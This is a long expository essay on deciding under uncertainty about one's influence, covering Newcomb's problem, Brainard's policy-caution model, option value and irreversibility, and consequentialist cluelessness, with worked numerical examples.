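If the act has no downside, it is worth doing whenever p is above zero. The agent should then choose as if she had influence, because she loses nothing if she has none. The same holds for a choice between two acts with equal downsides. Suppose a patient can take one of two medicines, neither of which has any downside. He is unsure whether they work, but thinks that if they do, the first would help him more. He should take the first, whether he puts the chance that they work at 90 per cent or 1 per cent.

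This reasoning works only if the agent can foresee what its influence would be. If the act might also do harm H, with probability q, the comparison becomes pB − qH − c. Acting can then be a mistake even if c is zero, and the agent needs some idea of how p compares with q.

When acting takes time or money, doubt about influence can be a good reason not to act. For example, a retired engineer notices a weak joint in the plans for her town's sea wall. Writing a report for the council would take her a week, which she values at £1,000. If the council changed the design, the town would save £200,000 in expected flood damage, and she cares about the town's money as much as her own. She should write the report if the chance that it will change the design is above 1,000/200,000, or 0.5 per cent. At 2 per cent, the expected gain is £4,000 − £1,000 = £3,000, while at 0.2 per cent there is an expected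 loss of £600.

Even at 0.2 per cent, she has some reason to find out more. If she could learn for certain whether the council would act on a report, she would write one only if it would, and her expected gain would be 0.002 × £199,000, or about £400. She should therefore be willing to make a few phone calls first. If she gives up, she will never find out whether her estimate was too low. This resembles what psychologists call learned helplessness.

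A well-known objection to comparing pB with c is that it leads to fanaticism, because a remote possibility can dominate the decision if B is large enough. Suppose someone tells the engineer that spending her £1,000 on an obscure project has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a disaster that would do £100 quadrillion of harm, counting all future generations. The expected benefit is £100,000, so the project is a far better use of the money than her report. If the chance is one in a quadrillion, the expected benefit is only £100 and she should refuse. Nobody could use evidence to distinguish these two probabilities, yet her decision depends on which one she accepts.

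Limiting how much any outcome can be worth would avoid this. If no benefit could be worth more than £1 billion to the engineer, she should never spend £1,000 on a chance below one in a million. Doubt about her influence could then stop her whatever was at stake. But such a limit has the drawback that the Kepler-186f example illustrates.

### Causing an outcome and being a sign of it

So far, influence has meant causing something, but an act can also be evidence of something it does not cause. If a coin with an unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads next time, though the first toss does not affect the second. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) distinguishes two theories of choice on this basis. Causal decision theory weights outcomes by how likely the act is to cause them. Evidential decision theory weights them by how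 likely they are given that the agent performs the act, whether or not the act causes them.

The two theories disagree about a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take only a closed box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already guessed what she will do. The closed box contains $1 million if he predicted she would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted she would take both.

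| | He predicted one box | He predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to causal decision theory, she should take both boxes. The predictor has already put the million in one box or left that box empty, so her choice cannot change the probability, q, that it is there. She expects q × $1,000,000 from taking only that box and $1,000 more from taking both. The unknown contents add the same expected amount to each option, so they cancel, as the election did for the councillor choosing a playground.

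According to evidential decision theory, she should take only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that it is full. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, calculate the expected values for a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time. Taking only the closed box has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Taking both boxes has an expected value of 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

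More generally, if the predictor is right with probability r, the evidential advantage of taking one box is

r × 1,000,000 − (1 − r) × 1,000,000 − 1,000 = (2r − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000

The rule pB − c applies here too. The benefit B is $1 million, the cost c is the $1,000 she leaves behind, and p is 2r − 1, the amount by which taking one box raises the probability that the closed box is full. An evidential theorist counts that increase as a kind of influence, so taking one box is justified if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. A causal theorist sets p at zero because the choice doesn't affect the contents.

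The two theories therefore differ on whether a settled but unknown fact should limit what the agent does. On the evidential theory, it gives her a reason to give up $1,000. On the causal theory, it gives her no such reason, and if she takes only one box, she gives up the money for an effect that her act does not have. On this view, her mistake is like the reverse of the one in the idle argument, where the patient ignores an effect that his act does have.

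The usual reply is that people who take one box end up richer. Lewis answered in *Why Aincha Rich* that those who take both boxes never had a million to win, because the predictor had reserved it for people who were going to choose irrationally. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, also thinks that this wealth does not vindicate evidential theory, because the theory's success does not generalise to other kinds of problem. In a 2020 survey of philosophers reported by Wikipedia's *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31.2 per cent taking one.

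Timing explains part of the disagreement. Before the predictor makes his guess, becoming the kind of person who takes one box can cause him to put the million in the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causal theorists can recommend acquiring that disposition and still hold that taking one box is irrational once the prediction has been made.

Real cases with the same structure usually involve a common cause. Suppose a gene produces both a disease and a liking for some harmless food. Eating the food is a sign of the disease, but avoiding it doesn't prevent the disease. Causal theorists would eat it, and this seems right. Evidential theorists often agree, arguing that someone who has noticed her liking for the food learns nothing more about whether she has the disease by eating it. The choice of theory makes no difference in most long-term planning, because an act is evidence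 about the future mainly through its effects.

### Predicting one's own choices

Gibbard and Harper also discuss a man in Damascus who learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow. Death wrote down the city weeks in advance, based on very reliable predictions of where the man would be. If the man decides to flee to Aleppo, he has strong evidence that Death is waiting there and that he would do better to stay, but if he decides to stay, he has equally strong evidence that he should flee.

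Hansson (2017), in *Uncertainty and Control*, traces the difficulty of the man in Damascus to an ambiguity in the word "uncertain". A student and her teacher may both be uncertain what grade she will get. The student's uncertainty is epistemic, Hansson's term for any lack of knowledge, including ignorance of how a chance event will turn out. The teacher's is what Hansson calls agentive, because he has not yet decided the grade. The man cannot tell whether his own movements are something for him to predict or to decide.

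The same problem arises without supernatural predictors. In one of Hansson's examples, a woman has decided to go to the gym twice a week and is wondering whether to buy a year's membership. Suppose membership costs £400 and a single visit costs £8. If she keeps to her plan, she will make 104 visits, which would cost £832 if she paid for each one. If she gives up after ten visits, paying for each would cost £80. With a probability q of keeping to the plan, her expected cost without membership is

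832q + 80(1 − q) = 80 + 752q

Membership is cheaper if q is above about 0.43. If she regards keeping to the plan as her own decision, q is 1 and she should buy it. But a consumer adviser has told her that most beginners don't keep to such plans. If she puts q at 0.3, her expected cost without membership is about £306, and she should pay for each visit. Buying the membership might also make her more likely to go, which complicates the comparison.

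Hansson doesn't think that either approach is always right. A secret agent should not accept a dangerous mission just because she has decided never to talk under torture. But someone trying to stay faithful to her partner should not say, as she accepts another drink, that she cannot control what happens next. Hansson suggests asking what a well-meaning outsider would advise. A doctor, for instance, may tell a smoker that he can quit if he tries, because believing it improves his chances. Hansson admits, however, that it is hard to make oneself believe something merely because the belief would be useful.

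Moral philosophers have a parallel debate about how an agent's future failings affect her present duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) illustrates it with Professor Procrastinate, whom a student has asked to comment on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and does the work, the student will get an excellent job. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a lesser job. If she agrees and doesn't do the work, the student will get no job. The professor can do the work, but if she agrees to, she won't.

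Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts she can perform. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because of what would actually happen if she agreed. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter defended a version of actualism in 1986. They argued that she ought to decline if the options are simply agreeing and declining, but that she ought to agree and then do the work if the options are whole courses of action.

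Although these two duties seem impossible to fulfil together, Jackson and Pargetter replied that she can still do everything she ought to do. If she agreed and did the work, it would no longer be true that she would fail to do it, so she would no longer have that reason to decline.

*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a philosophy blog post, objects that this reply fails when the future is uncertain. Suppose that agreeing and doing the work is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and agreeing but not doing the work is worth 0. If the professor has only a 5 per cent chance of doing the work once she agrees, agreeing has an expected value of 0.5, compared with 5 for declining. Even if she does go on to do the work, she was very unlikely to do so at the time she agreed. The post concludes that she ought to decline, because she can choose only her present act, not a whole sequence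 of acts.

Both positions can lead to disturbing results. Possibilists must say that the professor ought to agree even if her failure to do the work would drive the student to suicide. Actualists may have to say that a murderer ought to kill one person today if he would otherwise freely choose to kill ten tomorrow. They also seem to excuse people from duties merely for having bad characters.

Douglas Portmore's securitism is an intermediate view on which the answer depends on what the agent can settle now. Roughly, a later act is an option for her today if she could form an intention today that, together with reasonable attitudes, would lead her to perform it. If the professor would fail only because she is planning to break her promise, she can change her plan, so she ought to agree and do the work. If she would fail no matter how sincerely she intended to succeed, she should treat her failure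 as a fact about the future and decline. This is a plausible answer to Hansson's question, although critics object that it still excuses people whose characters are bad enough.

An agent who predicts her own failure may also have a reason to do more now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Apathetic Andy, who could donate to charity tomorrow but will do so only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which he finds tedious. On possibilism, he is allowed to play video games tonight because he could still donate tomorrow, but on actualism he has to read Singer because otherwise he won't donate.

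## Does uncertainty about the effects of one's acts call for doing less, doing more or waiting?

An agent that is unsure how well its acts work may do best to act less, act more or wait, depending on what it is unsure of and whether it can correct its mistakes later. The central bank in the earlier example could ignore the spread of possible shocks because it knew exactly how strongly interest rates affect inflation. Real central banks don't know this, and much of the research on how to act under such uncertainty comes from economists trying to advise them.

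### Smaller acts

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied an agent that chooses the size of an act, u, to bring an outcome, y, close to a target. The outcome is

y = b·u + c

Here b is the effect of each unit of the act, and c is everything else that affects the outcome. The agent thinks b has mean m and variance s², and that c varies independently of b with variance v. The gap is the distance between the target and the outcome the agent would expect if it did nothing.

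As before, the loss is the squared distance from the target. Its expected value is the square of the average miss plus the variance of the outcome:

E[loss] = (gap − m·u)² + s²·u² + v

A larger act brings the average outcome closer to the target, but it also magnifies the uncertainty about b. The loss is smallest where its slope, −2m(gap − m·u) + 2s²·u, is zero, so the best act is

u = m·gap / (m² + s²)

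With a gap of 10 and an average effect of 1, this gives the following results.

| Uncertainty about the effect (s) | Best act | Expected loss from the best act | Expected loss from an act of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 20 | 25 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 80 | 400 |

Uncertainty about b changes which act is best, but the variance of c does not, because it adds the same amount, v, to every loss in the table. If s is 1, acting as though the effect were certain is no better on average than doing nothing, since both have an expected loss of 100.

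The best act gets smaller as s grows, but it reaches zero only if m is zero. Uncertainty does not imply inaction, as Williams (2013) told central bankers facing such doubts.

As the average effect m weakens, the best act at first gets larger, because the agent needs more of it to close the gap. According to *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, this reverses once m falls below s. If s is 0.5, the best act rises from 8 to 10 as m falls from 1 to 0.5, but then drops to 8 when m is 0.25 and to less than 4 when m is 0.1. It shrinks because an act with a weak average effect may well push the outcome the wrong way. An agent for which m is zero could still have a lot of influence, because b might be large in either direction, but none of that influence is foreseeable, and in this model the agent should do nothing.

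Central bankers take Brainard's result seriously. Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, said in 2019 that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". The Banque de France also quotes Jerome Powell, as chair of the US Federal Reserve, comparing the problem to choosing the first dose of a medicine whose strength is unknown. Both comparisons include a chance to act again, which Brainard's model lacks. A person in a dark room can take another step, and a doctor can raise the dose after seeing how the patient responds. In Brainard's model, the agent should hold back even though it acts only once.

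*Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* shows that an agent that can act repeatedly should close the gap in stages. Suppose the gap stays open until the agent closes it and the effect of each act varies independently, with s at 0.5. The agent should then always aim to close 80 per cent of the remaining gap, so a gap of 10 shrinks on average to 2 and then to 0.4.

Having more than one way to act also helps. Brainard found that an agent with a single target should generally use every instrument it has, for the same reason that investors spread their money. With two instruments whose effects are independent and equally uncertain (m is 1 and s is 0.5 for both), the agent should use 4.4 units of each. Its expected loss falls from 20 to 11, although it does slightly more in total than it would with one instrument. But if one instrument has a known effect and no drawbacks,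 the agent has no reason to use the other until that one runs out. Williams similarly advises central banks to rely first on ordinary changes in interest rates, which they understand better than newer measures.

### Stronger action

Brainard's model assumes that b and c are independent. If they are not, uncertainty can call for a larger act. If the act works best when other forces push the outcome down, a larger act helps offset those forces and makes the outcome less variable. In the example with s at 0.5, if c has a standard deviation of 6 and always falls when b rises, the best act is 10.4 instead of 8.

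Shupp (1976), in *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies*, found a reason for stronger action that doesn't require such a correlation. In his model, a government uses public spending to bring national income back to its target. The gap between income and the target in each period depends on how much of the previous gap persists, the effect of the spending and random shocks. Uncertainty about the shocks didn't change the best response. Uncertainty about the effect of spending made the best response weaker, as in Brainard's model, but uncertainty about how much of the gap would persist made it stronger.

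A gardener dealing with an invasive weed has the same problem in a simpler form. The weed covers 10 square metres, and clearing u square metres of it costs her 2u² in effort. In each of the next two years, the damage is the square of the area that the weed covers. If whatever she leaves stays the same size in both years, her total cost is

2(10 − u)² + 2u²

which is smallest when she clears 5 square metres. Now suppose that after the first year the remaining patch is equally likely to die out or double. Its average size in the second year is unchanged, but the average of its squared size is twice as large, so her expected cost becomes

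3(10 − u)² + 2u²

and she should clear 6. The unknown growth rate multiplies whatever she leaves, so clearing more also reduces the uncertainty about the second year. If clearing cost her nothing, she would remove the whole patch in either case. Shupp's result likewise depends on action being costly, since otherwise the government would already be closing the whole gap.

He also simulated a larger model with two policy instruments and twelve periods. The figures below are the sizes of the best first response.

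| What is uncertain | First instrument | Second instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8 | 15.9 |
| Random shocks | 31.8 | 15.9 |
| Persistence (two versions) | 34.3 or 35.1 | 17.6 or 17.5 |
| Effect of both instruments | 26.9 | 13.5 |
| Effect of the first instrument only | 23.1 | 25.0 |
| All of these | 29.5 | 14.8 |

When every kind of uncertainty is present, the government should do slightly less than it would under certainty, but only because uncertainty about the effects of its actions outweighs the persistence.

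Later economists often reached similar conclusions about inflation. In *Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty*, a Bank of Canada review, Mendes, Murchison and Wilkins (2017) call Brainard's result a rather special case. They explain that underestimating how long inflation persists does more harm than overestimating it, so a central bank should lean towards acting as though persistence were high. But *Uncertainty and Simple Monetary Policy Rules* (1999), a Bank of England study, tested a simple policy rule on a five-equation model of the British economy and found that uncertainty about the effects of policy called for weaker responses, as Brainard had predicted.

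Shupp's results can reverse if the loss depends on the act and the gap in combination. Acting against a gap sometimes brings a benefit besides narrowing it, and this benefit grows with the gap. If the benefit is large enough, the agent will overshoot the target. Uncertainty about persistence increases the expected loss from any remaining distance on either side of the target, so an agent that would overshoot should respond to this uncertainty by doing less.

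His other reversal involves temporary wage controls. The government chooses how far wages may rise beyond productivity, and it wants to slow inflation without letting wages fall too far behind prices. If it is unsure how strongly wages affect prices, it should keep the permitted rise small, just as Brainard's agent keeps u small. But a smaller permitted rise is a stricter control, so for many plausible values this uncertainty makes the best policy more forceful.

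As the wage example helps to show, Brainard's result implies that the agent should move towards the setting whose effects it knows best, which is not always inaction. For someone who has taken a drug for twenty years, that setting may be the usual dose, because nobody knows what would happen if she stopped.

### Planning for the worst

All these calculations need an average and a variance, which an agent facing ambiguity may not have. One alternative is worst-case control, which engineers call robust control. The agent lists the models it considers possible and chooses the act whose worst result across the list is least bad.

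In Brainard's problem with a gap of 10, suppose the effect b could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. An agent that followed Brainard's rule and gave equal probability to 0.5 and 1.5 would choose an act of 8, which would miss the target by 6 if b were 0.5 and by 2 if b were 1.5. An agent that minimized its worst possible miss would choose an act of 10, which would miss by at most 5. Here, planning for the worst case leads to stronger action than Brainard's rule does.

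If the possible effects extend down to 0.1, the act with the least bad worst case rises to 12.5. Onatski and Stock found something similar in a model of monetary policy, where the possibility that interest rates have almost no effect favoured stronger action. But if the agent thinks its act might backfire, with b anywhere from −0.5 to 2.5, every act above zero has a worse worst case than doing nothing, so the agent should not act. Under Brainard's rule, with equal probability on the two extremes, the agent would still choose an act of about 3.

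Worst-case control therefore has no general tendency towards boldness or caution. Thomas Sargent, who helped introduce it to economics, argued that the result depends on which disasters the agent is trying to avoid. Most applications to central banks have favoured stronger action because the disaster they consider is uncontrolled inflation or unemployment. Onatski and Williams, in *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, warn that different assumptions about the uncertainty can lead to drastically different "robust" advice. An agent that cannot assign probabilities to the possibilities must still decide which ones to include, and this decision can determine whether it acts.

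### When other people expect caution

Caution can also fail because other people anticipate it. *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2019) shows how this could happen to a central bank that follows Brainard's rule.

Suppose a shock will push inflation 2 points above target. Raising the interest rate by 1 point lowers inflation by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation (s) of 0.5. Under Brainard's rule, the bank offsets 80 per cent of the shock by raising the rate 1.6 points, which leaves inflation 0.4 points above target on average.

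But firms set their prices partly according to the inflation they expect. If they see the shock coming and know that the bank will offset only 80 per cent of it, they expect inflation to be above target and raise their prices further. The bank offsets 80 per cent of that increase too, which leaves a little more inflation for firms to expect, and so on. Let e be the amount by which expected inflation ends up above target. It must equal the fifth of the total push that the bank does not offset:

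e = 0.2 × (2 + e)

So e is 0.5, and the total push is 2.5 points. The bank raises the rate by 80 per cent of that, or 2 points. It would have raised the rate by the same amount if it had ignored its uncertainty, but inflation would then have been on target instead of half a point above it.

A bank that could commit itself to offsetting foreseen shocks in full would avoid this, because firms would expect inflation to stay on target. Dupraz and his co-authors also suggest appointing a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does. Caution remains the right response to shocks that take firms by surprise, since firms haven't had time to adjust their expectations. If firms learn about a shock gradually, the bank can hold back at first but must eventually raise rates as far as it would have without caution.

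The model is too simple to estimate how much this worsens results for real central banks, as the Banque de France acknowledges. It also applies only when the outcome depends on what people expect the agent to do, so it does not apply to a town planning a cautious storm wall, because the plan does not affect the storm's strength.

### Acting in order to learn

In the cases so far, the agent learned nothing from its acts that it could use later. In many problems, however, it can learn how well its acts work by trying them. Control engineers call this dual control, because each act is meant both to move the outcome towards the target and to produce information.

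Suppose an agent wants to close a gap of 10 in each of two periods. Each unit of action has an effect b, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and is the same in both periods. This is somewhat like turning one of two unmarked shower taps, which could make the water warmer or colder. Because the average effect is zero, Brainard's rule tells the agent to do nothing in either period, and it loses 100, the square of the gap, each time.

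Suppose the agent tries an act of 1 in the first period. The outcome moves 1 unit closer to the target or 1 unit further away, which gives an average loss of (81 + 121)/2 = 101. The agent then knows which way the act works and can close the gap in the second period, so its total expected loss is 101 instead of 200.

The agent had influence from the beginning, but it could foresee that influence only after the experiment. An agent that waited until it could predict the direction of its influence would have waited forever, because it could learn the direction only by acting.

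Random shocks now affect the choice, though they did not in Brainard's model. If c is constant, the agent can learn b from even the smallest act, but if c varies by several units, that variation could easily hide the effect of an act of size 1, and the agent needs a larger experiment. An experiment of size u adds u² to the first period's expected loss, so beyond some size the added loss exceeds the value of the information.

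The Reserve Bank of Australia paper cites Volker Wieland's argument that cautious policy deprives central banks of the chance to learn how the economy works, but adds that experiments could be especially harmful if the economy responds disproportionately to large changes. Experimenting is useless if a policy's effect changes unpredictably from one period to the next, as in Shupp's model, because one result doesn't help predict the next.

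### Waiting before an irreversible step

If information will arrive without the agent doing anything, it may be better to wait, particularly before doing something that can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, made this argument about the development of wild land.

Suppose a council is considering whether to drain a marsh for housing. The project will turn out to be worth either +10 or −8, with equal probability, depending on how much the marsh protects the area from floods. Starting now has an expected value of

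0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1

The usual test in cost-benefit analysis is whether the expected value is positive, so the project passes. But suppose that a study will reveal the truth in a year, and the council multiplies next year's values by a discount factor of 0.9. If it waits, it will build only if the news is good, which is worth

0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 4.5

The council should wait, even though the project looks worthwhile today. Uncertainty alone is not a reason to delay, because if no study were under way and the council would learn nothing more in the next year, waiting would be worth only 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, slightly less than starting at once.

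Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the value of learning as a difference between two quantities:

E[max(build, don't build)] − max(E[build], E[don't build])

The left-hand part, 5 here, is the average result if the council learns the truth before choosing. The right-hand part, 1, is the best it can do if it chooses without learning the truth. The difference is never negative, because a council that knows the truth can still make the choice it would have made in ignorance. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages and so left this difference out.

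Waiting avoids a loss of 8 if the news is bad, but reduces the benefit from 10 to 9 if the news is good. If p is the probability of good news, the council should therefore wait when 8(1 − p) is greater than p, that is, when p is below 89 per cent. If it had no prospect of learning more, it should start whenever p is above 44 per cent. Between 44 and 89 per cent, the council should wait only because it expects to learn.

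Waiting would also be worse than starting now if the council could reverse the project and recover the whole loss. The council would then gain 10 if things went well and nothing otherwise, so starting now would be worth 5, compared with 4.5 for waiting. The argument for delay requires irreversibility as well as uncertainty and a chance to learn, a condition the OECD also sets out in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis.

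Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar theory for firms deciding when to invest, and Fisher argued that its option value was equivalent to the one in environmental economics. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the two. The environmental version measures what learning adds if the council leaves the marsh alone for now (4.5 − 0.9 = 3.6). The investment version measures the net advantage of waiting over starting now (4.5 − 1 = 3.5). The difference is the 0.1 that the council would lose by waiting without learning.

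The council could only drain the whole marsh or leave it alone. If it could drain any fraction, the reasoning would be more complicated, and Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the standard conclusions need changing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* presents results suggesting that the tendency to hold back is more general than economists had recognised, but this tendency can fail when people care strongly about keeping their consumption steady over time.

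In other problems, the uncertainty never ends. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, considers a society that can pay a large, unrecoverable cost to stop emitting a pollutant. The harm done by each unit of pollution drifts up and down at random, so society always knows today's harm but never next year's. It should neither act as soon as the benefits exceed the costs nor wait until it is certain. Instead, it should act once the harm reaches a threshold, which is the standard cost-benefit threshold multiplied by

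γ / (γ − 1)

where γ is a number above 1 that falls as the uncertainty grows. With an interest rate of 4 per cent, no upward or downward trend in the harm and a typical yearly change of 20 per cent, γ is 2. Society should then wait until the harm is twice as great as the usual test would require. If the typical change is only 10 per cent, the multiplier is about 1.4.

### When delay is irreversible

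Waiting can close off choices as well as keep them open. Pindyck points out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. Money spent on pollution controls may be impossible to recover, which favours waiting, but the damage from pollution may be impossible to repair, which favours acting now.

A hypothetical factory discharges waste into a lake and will close after two years. The lake has an even chance of being sensitive, in which case a single year of discharge will do permanent damage worth 20. Filtering the waste costs 6 a year. After the first year, scientists will know whether the lake is sensitive. As before, the discount factor is 0.9.

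If the factory does nothing, the expected damage is 10. Filtering for both years costs 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4, so doing nothing is the better of these two plans. But the factory could filter for one year and continue only if the lake proves sensitive. This costs 6 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 6 = 8.7 on average, less than the expected damage from doing nothing. Here the prospect of learning more is a reason to act at once, because acting preserves a choice that waiting might destroy.

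If the factory had to pay the whole 11.4 in advance, it could not save money by stopping early, and filtering would no longer be worthwhile. The uncertainty about the lake is the same in both cases, so the decision depends on whether the factory can stop paying once it knows the answer.

In many real policy decisions, both the costs of the policy and the damage it would prevent are partly irreversible. Pindyck describes work by Charles Kolstad on emissions that remain in the environment permanently. If society can recover the cost of reducing them, the prospect of faster learning calls for lower emissions now, but if some of the cost is unrecoverable, that prospect could call for either lower or higher emissions. According to the economist Charles Sims, the irreversible costs of a policy often matter more than the irreversible damage, although he set out to re-examine this for cases where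 the damage begins at an avoidable tipping point.

A central bank that waits can also lose the chance to act effectively. Mendes and colleagues accept that a bank may reasonably wait for more information after a small shock, since reversing a decision has drawbacks. But if interest rates might soon reach the lowest level at which cutting them still works, they think the bank should cut more aggressively before that happens. A long recession can do lasting harm, because people who are unemployed for years lose skills. Acharya and colleagues, whose work Dupraz and his co-authors describe, showed that a central bank that fails to act promptly in these conditions can leave the economy in a slump from which it recovers slowly or not at all.

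## Can distant consequences be so unknown that they give no reason to act?

An agent may greatly influence the distant future without having any idea whether its influence is for better or worse. It can't find out by trying a policy, watching the next thousand years and then choosing again. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that this kind of ignorance refutes consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences.

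### Lenman's argument

Lenman imagines a bandit, Richard, who raids a German village around 100 BC and, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman, Angie. She turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Hitler's victims are also victims of Richard's decision to spare her. Shiller explains in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* that this requires little coincidence. Over a hundred generations, Hitler's family tree has about 2¹⁰⁰ places for ancestors, far more than the number of people alive then. Most people of Angie's time who had any descendants in the twentieth century were therefore ancestors of Hitler.

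MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out his argument in nine steps:

1. Acts that affect who will exist typically have enormous effects that nobody can foresee.
2. Many of the most important acts affect who will exist, and a great many trivial acts do so indirectly.
3. So the foreseeable consequences of these acts are a tiny part of their actual consequences.
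4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly ever tell whether we are acting rightly.
6. Hitler's decision to start the Holocaust greatly affected who would exist.
7. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly tell whether that decision was wrong.
8. But we can easily tell that it was wrong.
9. So consequentialism is false.

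Shiller rejects the first step, provided that some events are a matter of real chance. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck doesn't affect which card is likely to be on top after a fair shuffle. If history works like a shuffle, sparing Angie made it possible for Hitler himself to be born, but it may not have changed the chance that someone just like him would take power. Each act leaves open a huge number of possible futures, and Shiller argues that the sets of futures left open by two ordinary acts are as similar as two large random samples from one population. In that case, most acts have very little influence on the general course of history. But he admits that nobody knows whether any events are truly a matter of chance, and Greaves, who thinks that the effects of small acts grow, assumes that none are.

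Many consequentialists would reject the fourth step instead, because they judge acts by expected consequences rather than actual ones. Suppose one act has a foreseeable advantage of 1 unit over another, and 10,000 later effects each add 1 unit to that advantage or subtract 1 from it, as if by the toss of a coin. These effects will typically add up to a net gain or loss of about 80 units, so the act that looked better will turn out better only 50.4 per cent of the time. But its expected advantage is still 1 unit, because the later effects are as likely to help as to harm.

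Lenman objects that this reply assumes a principle of indifference, that an agent should give equal probabilities to possibilities its evidence doesn't distinguish. The principle leads to contradictions if it applies without restriction. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf and you know only that its cover has a single colour. If you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", the probability of red is 1/2, but if you divide them into ten colours, including red, it is 1/10.

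Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Someone who knows nothing about a coin except that it has two sides should surely give heads a probability of 1/2, and medical statistics often starts from a similar assumption. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, doubts that anyone can defend the principle independently, but argues that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality, in which case Lenman's objection would threaten far more than consequentialism.

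In another reply, Lenman suggests that a consequentialist could justify going by expected consequences only by showing that doing so has the best actual consequences, and nobody knows whether it does. The MIT notes answer that expected consequences might themselves be what makes an act right. A forum post that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, adds that what matters morally is a separate question from whether we can reliably track it. A theory could be correct about what matters even if it were a poor guide to action.

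### Simple and complex cluelessness

The principle of indifference is most plausible when the possibilities are symmetrical. For example, stopping for an old lady might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might not stopping. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. In what she calls complex cluelessness, an agent has some reason to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would tend to be much better than those of another, some reason to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.

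The main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) cites an estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell that the foundation saves a young child's life for about $4,500. Saving children also affects population size, but even the direction of that effect is disputed. Each survivor adds to the population directly, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. Some studies find that the fall in births fully offsets the lives saved, while others find only a partial offset.

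It is also unclear whether a larger population would be good or bad. More people may put more strain on the environment, but they may also produce more inventions. Greaves also cites Emily Clough's worry that health services paid for by foreign donors may weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. Any of these effects could be larger than the direct benefit to the children.

The case for thinking that the world has too many people rests on different evidence from the case for thinking that it has too few, so the arguments do not mirror each other. Greaves sees no plausible principle that would require equal probabilities merely because the arguments on both sides are inconclusive. Yim (2019) argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she believes.

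Greaves herself wonders how serious the problem is. People face conflicting reasons of the same kind when they choose a job, decide whether to have children or consider giving up caffeine, and most of them manage to decide without much distress. She suggests that either donors who feel paralysed are overreacting or something else explains their unease.

### Ranges instead of single probabilities

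Some philosophers think that a rational agent with such mixed evidence should have imprecise probabilities, meaning a set of all the probabilities the evidence leaves reasonable, rather than a single probability. An act then has a range of expected utilities.

Suppose a donor is choosing between A, a bednet charity, and B, a charity that grants wishes to sick children. The direct effects of A are better by 1 unit. Its long-run effects will be either 10 units better than B's or 10 units worse. If q is the probability that they will be better, the expected advantage of A is

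1 + 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 9

If the evidence allows any q from 0.3 to 0.85, this advantage runs from −3 to +8.

| Probability that A has the better long-run effects | Expected advantage of A over B |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | −3 |
| 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 8 |

Mogensen considers the maximality rule, which says that an agent should prefer one act to another only if the first has higher expected utility on every probability function in the set. The agent may choose any act unless it prefers another to it. Under this rule, the donor may therefore give to either charity.

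This differs from a tie, in which a small bonus would settle the choice. If the direct advantage of A rose from 1 to 3, the range would become −1 to +10, and the donor could still choose either. The rule would require A only if its direct advantage exceeded 4.

Mogensen argues that real donors are in a similar position. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, saving one child would be a mistake if it raised the risk of extinction by more than one in ten quadrillion. Nobody can rule out such a small increase. Mogensen thinks projects meant to reduce the risk may face the same problem, because there is little evidence that they work.

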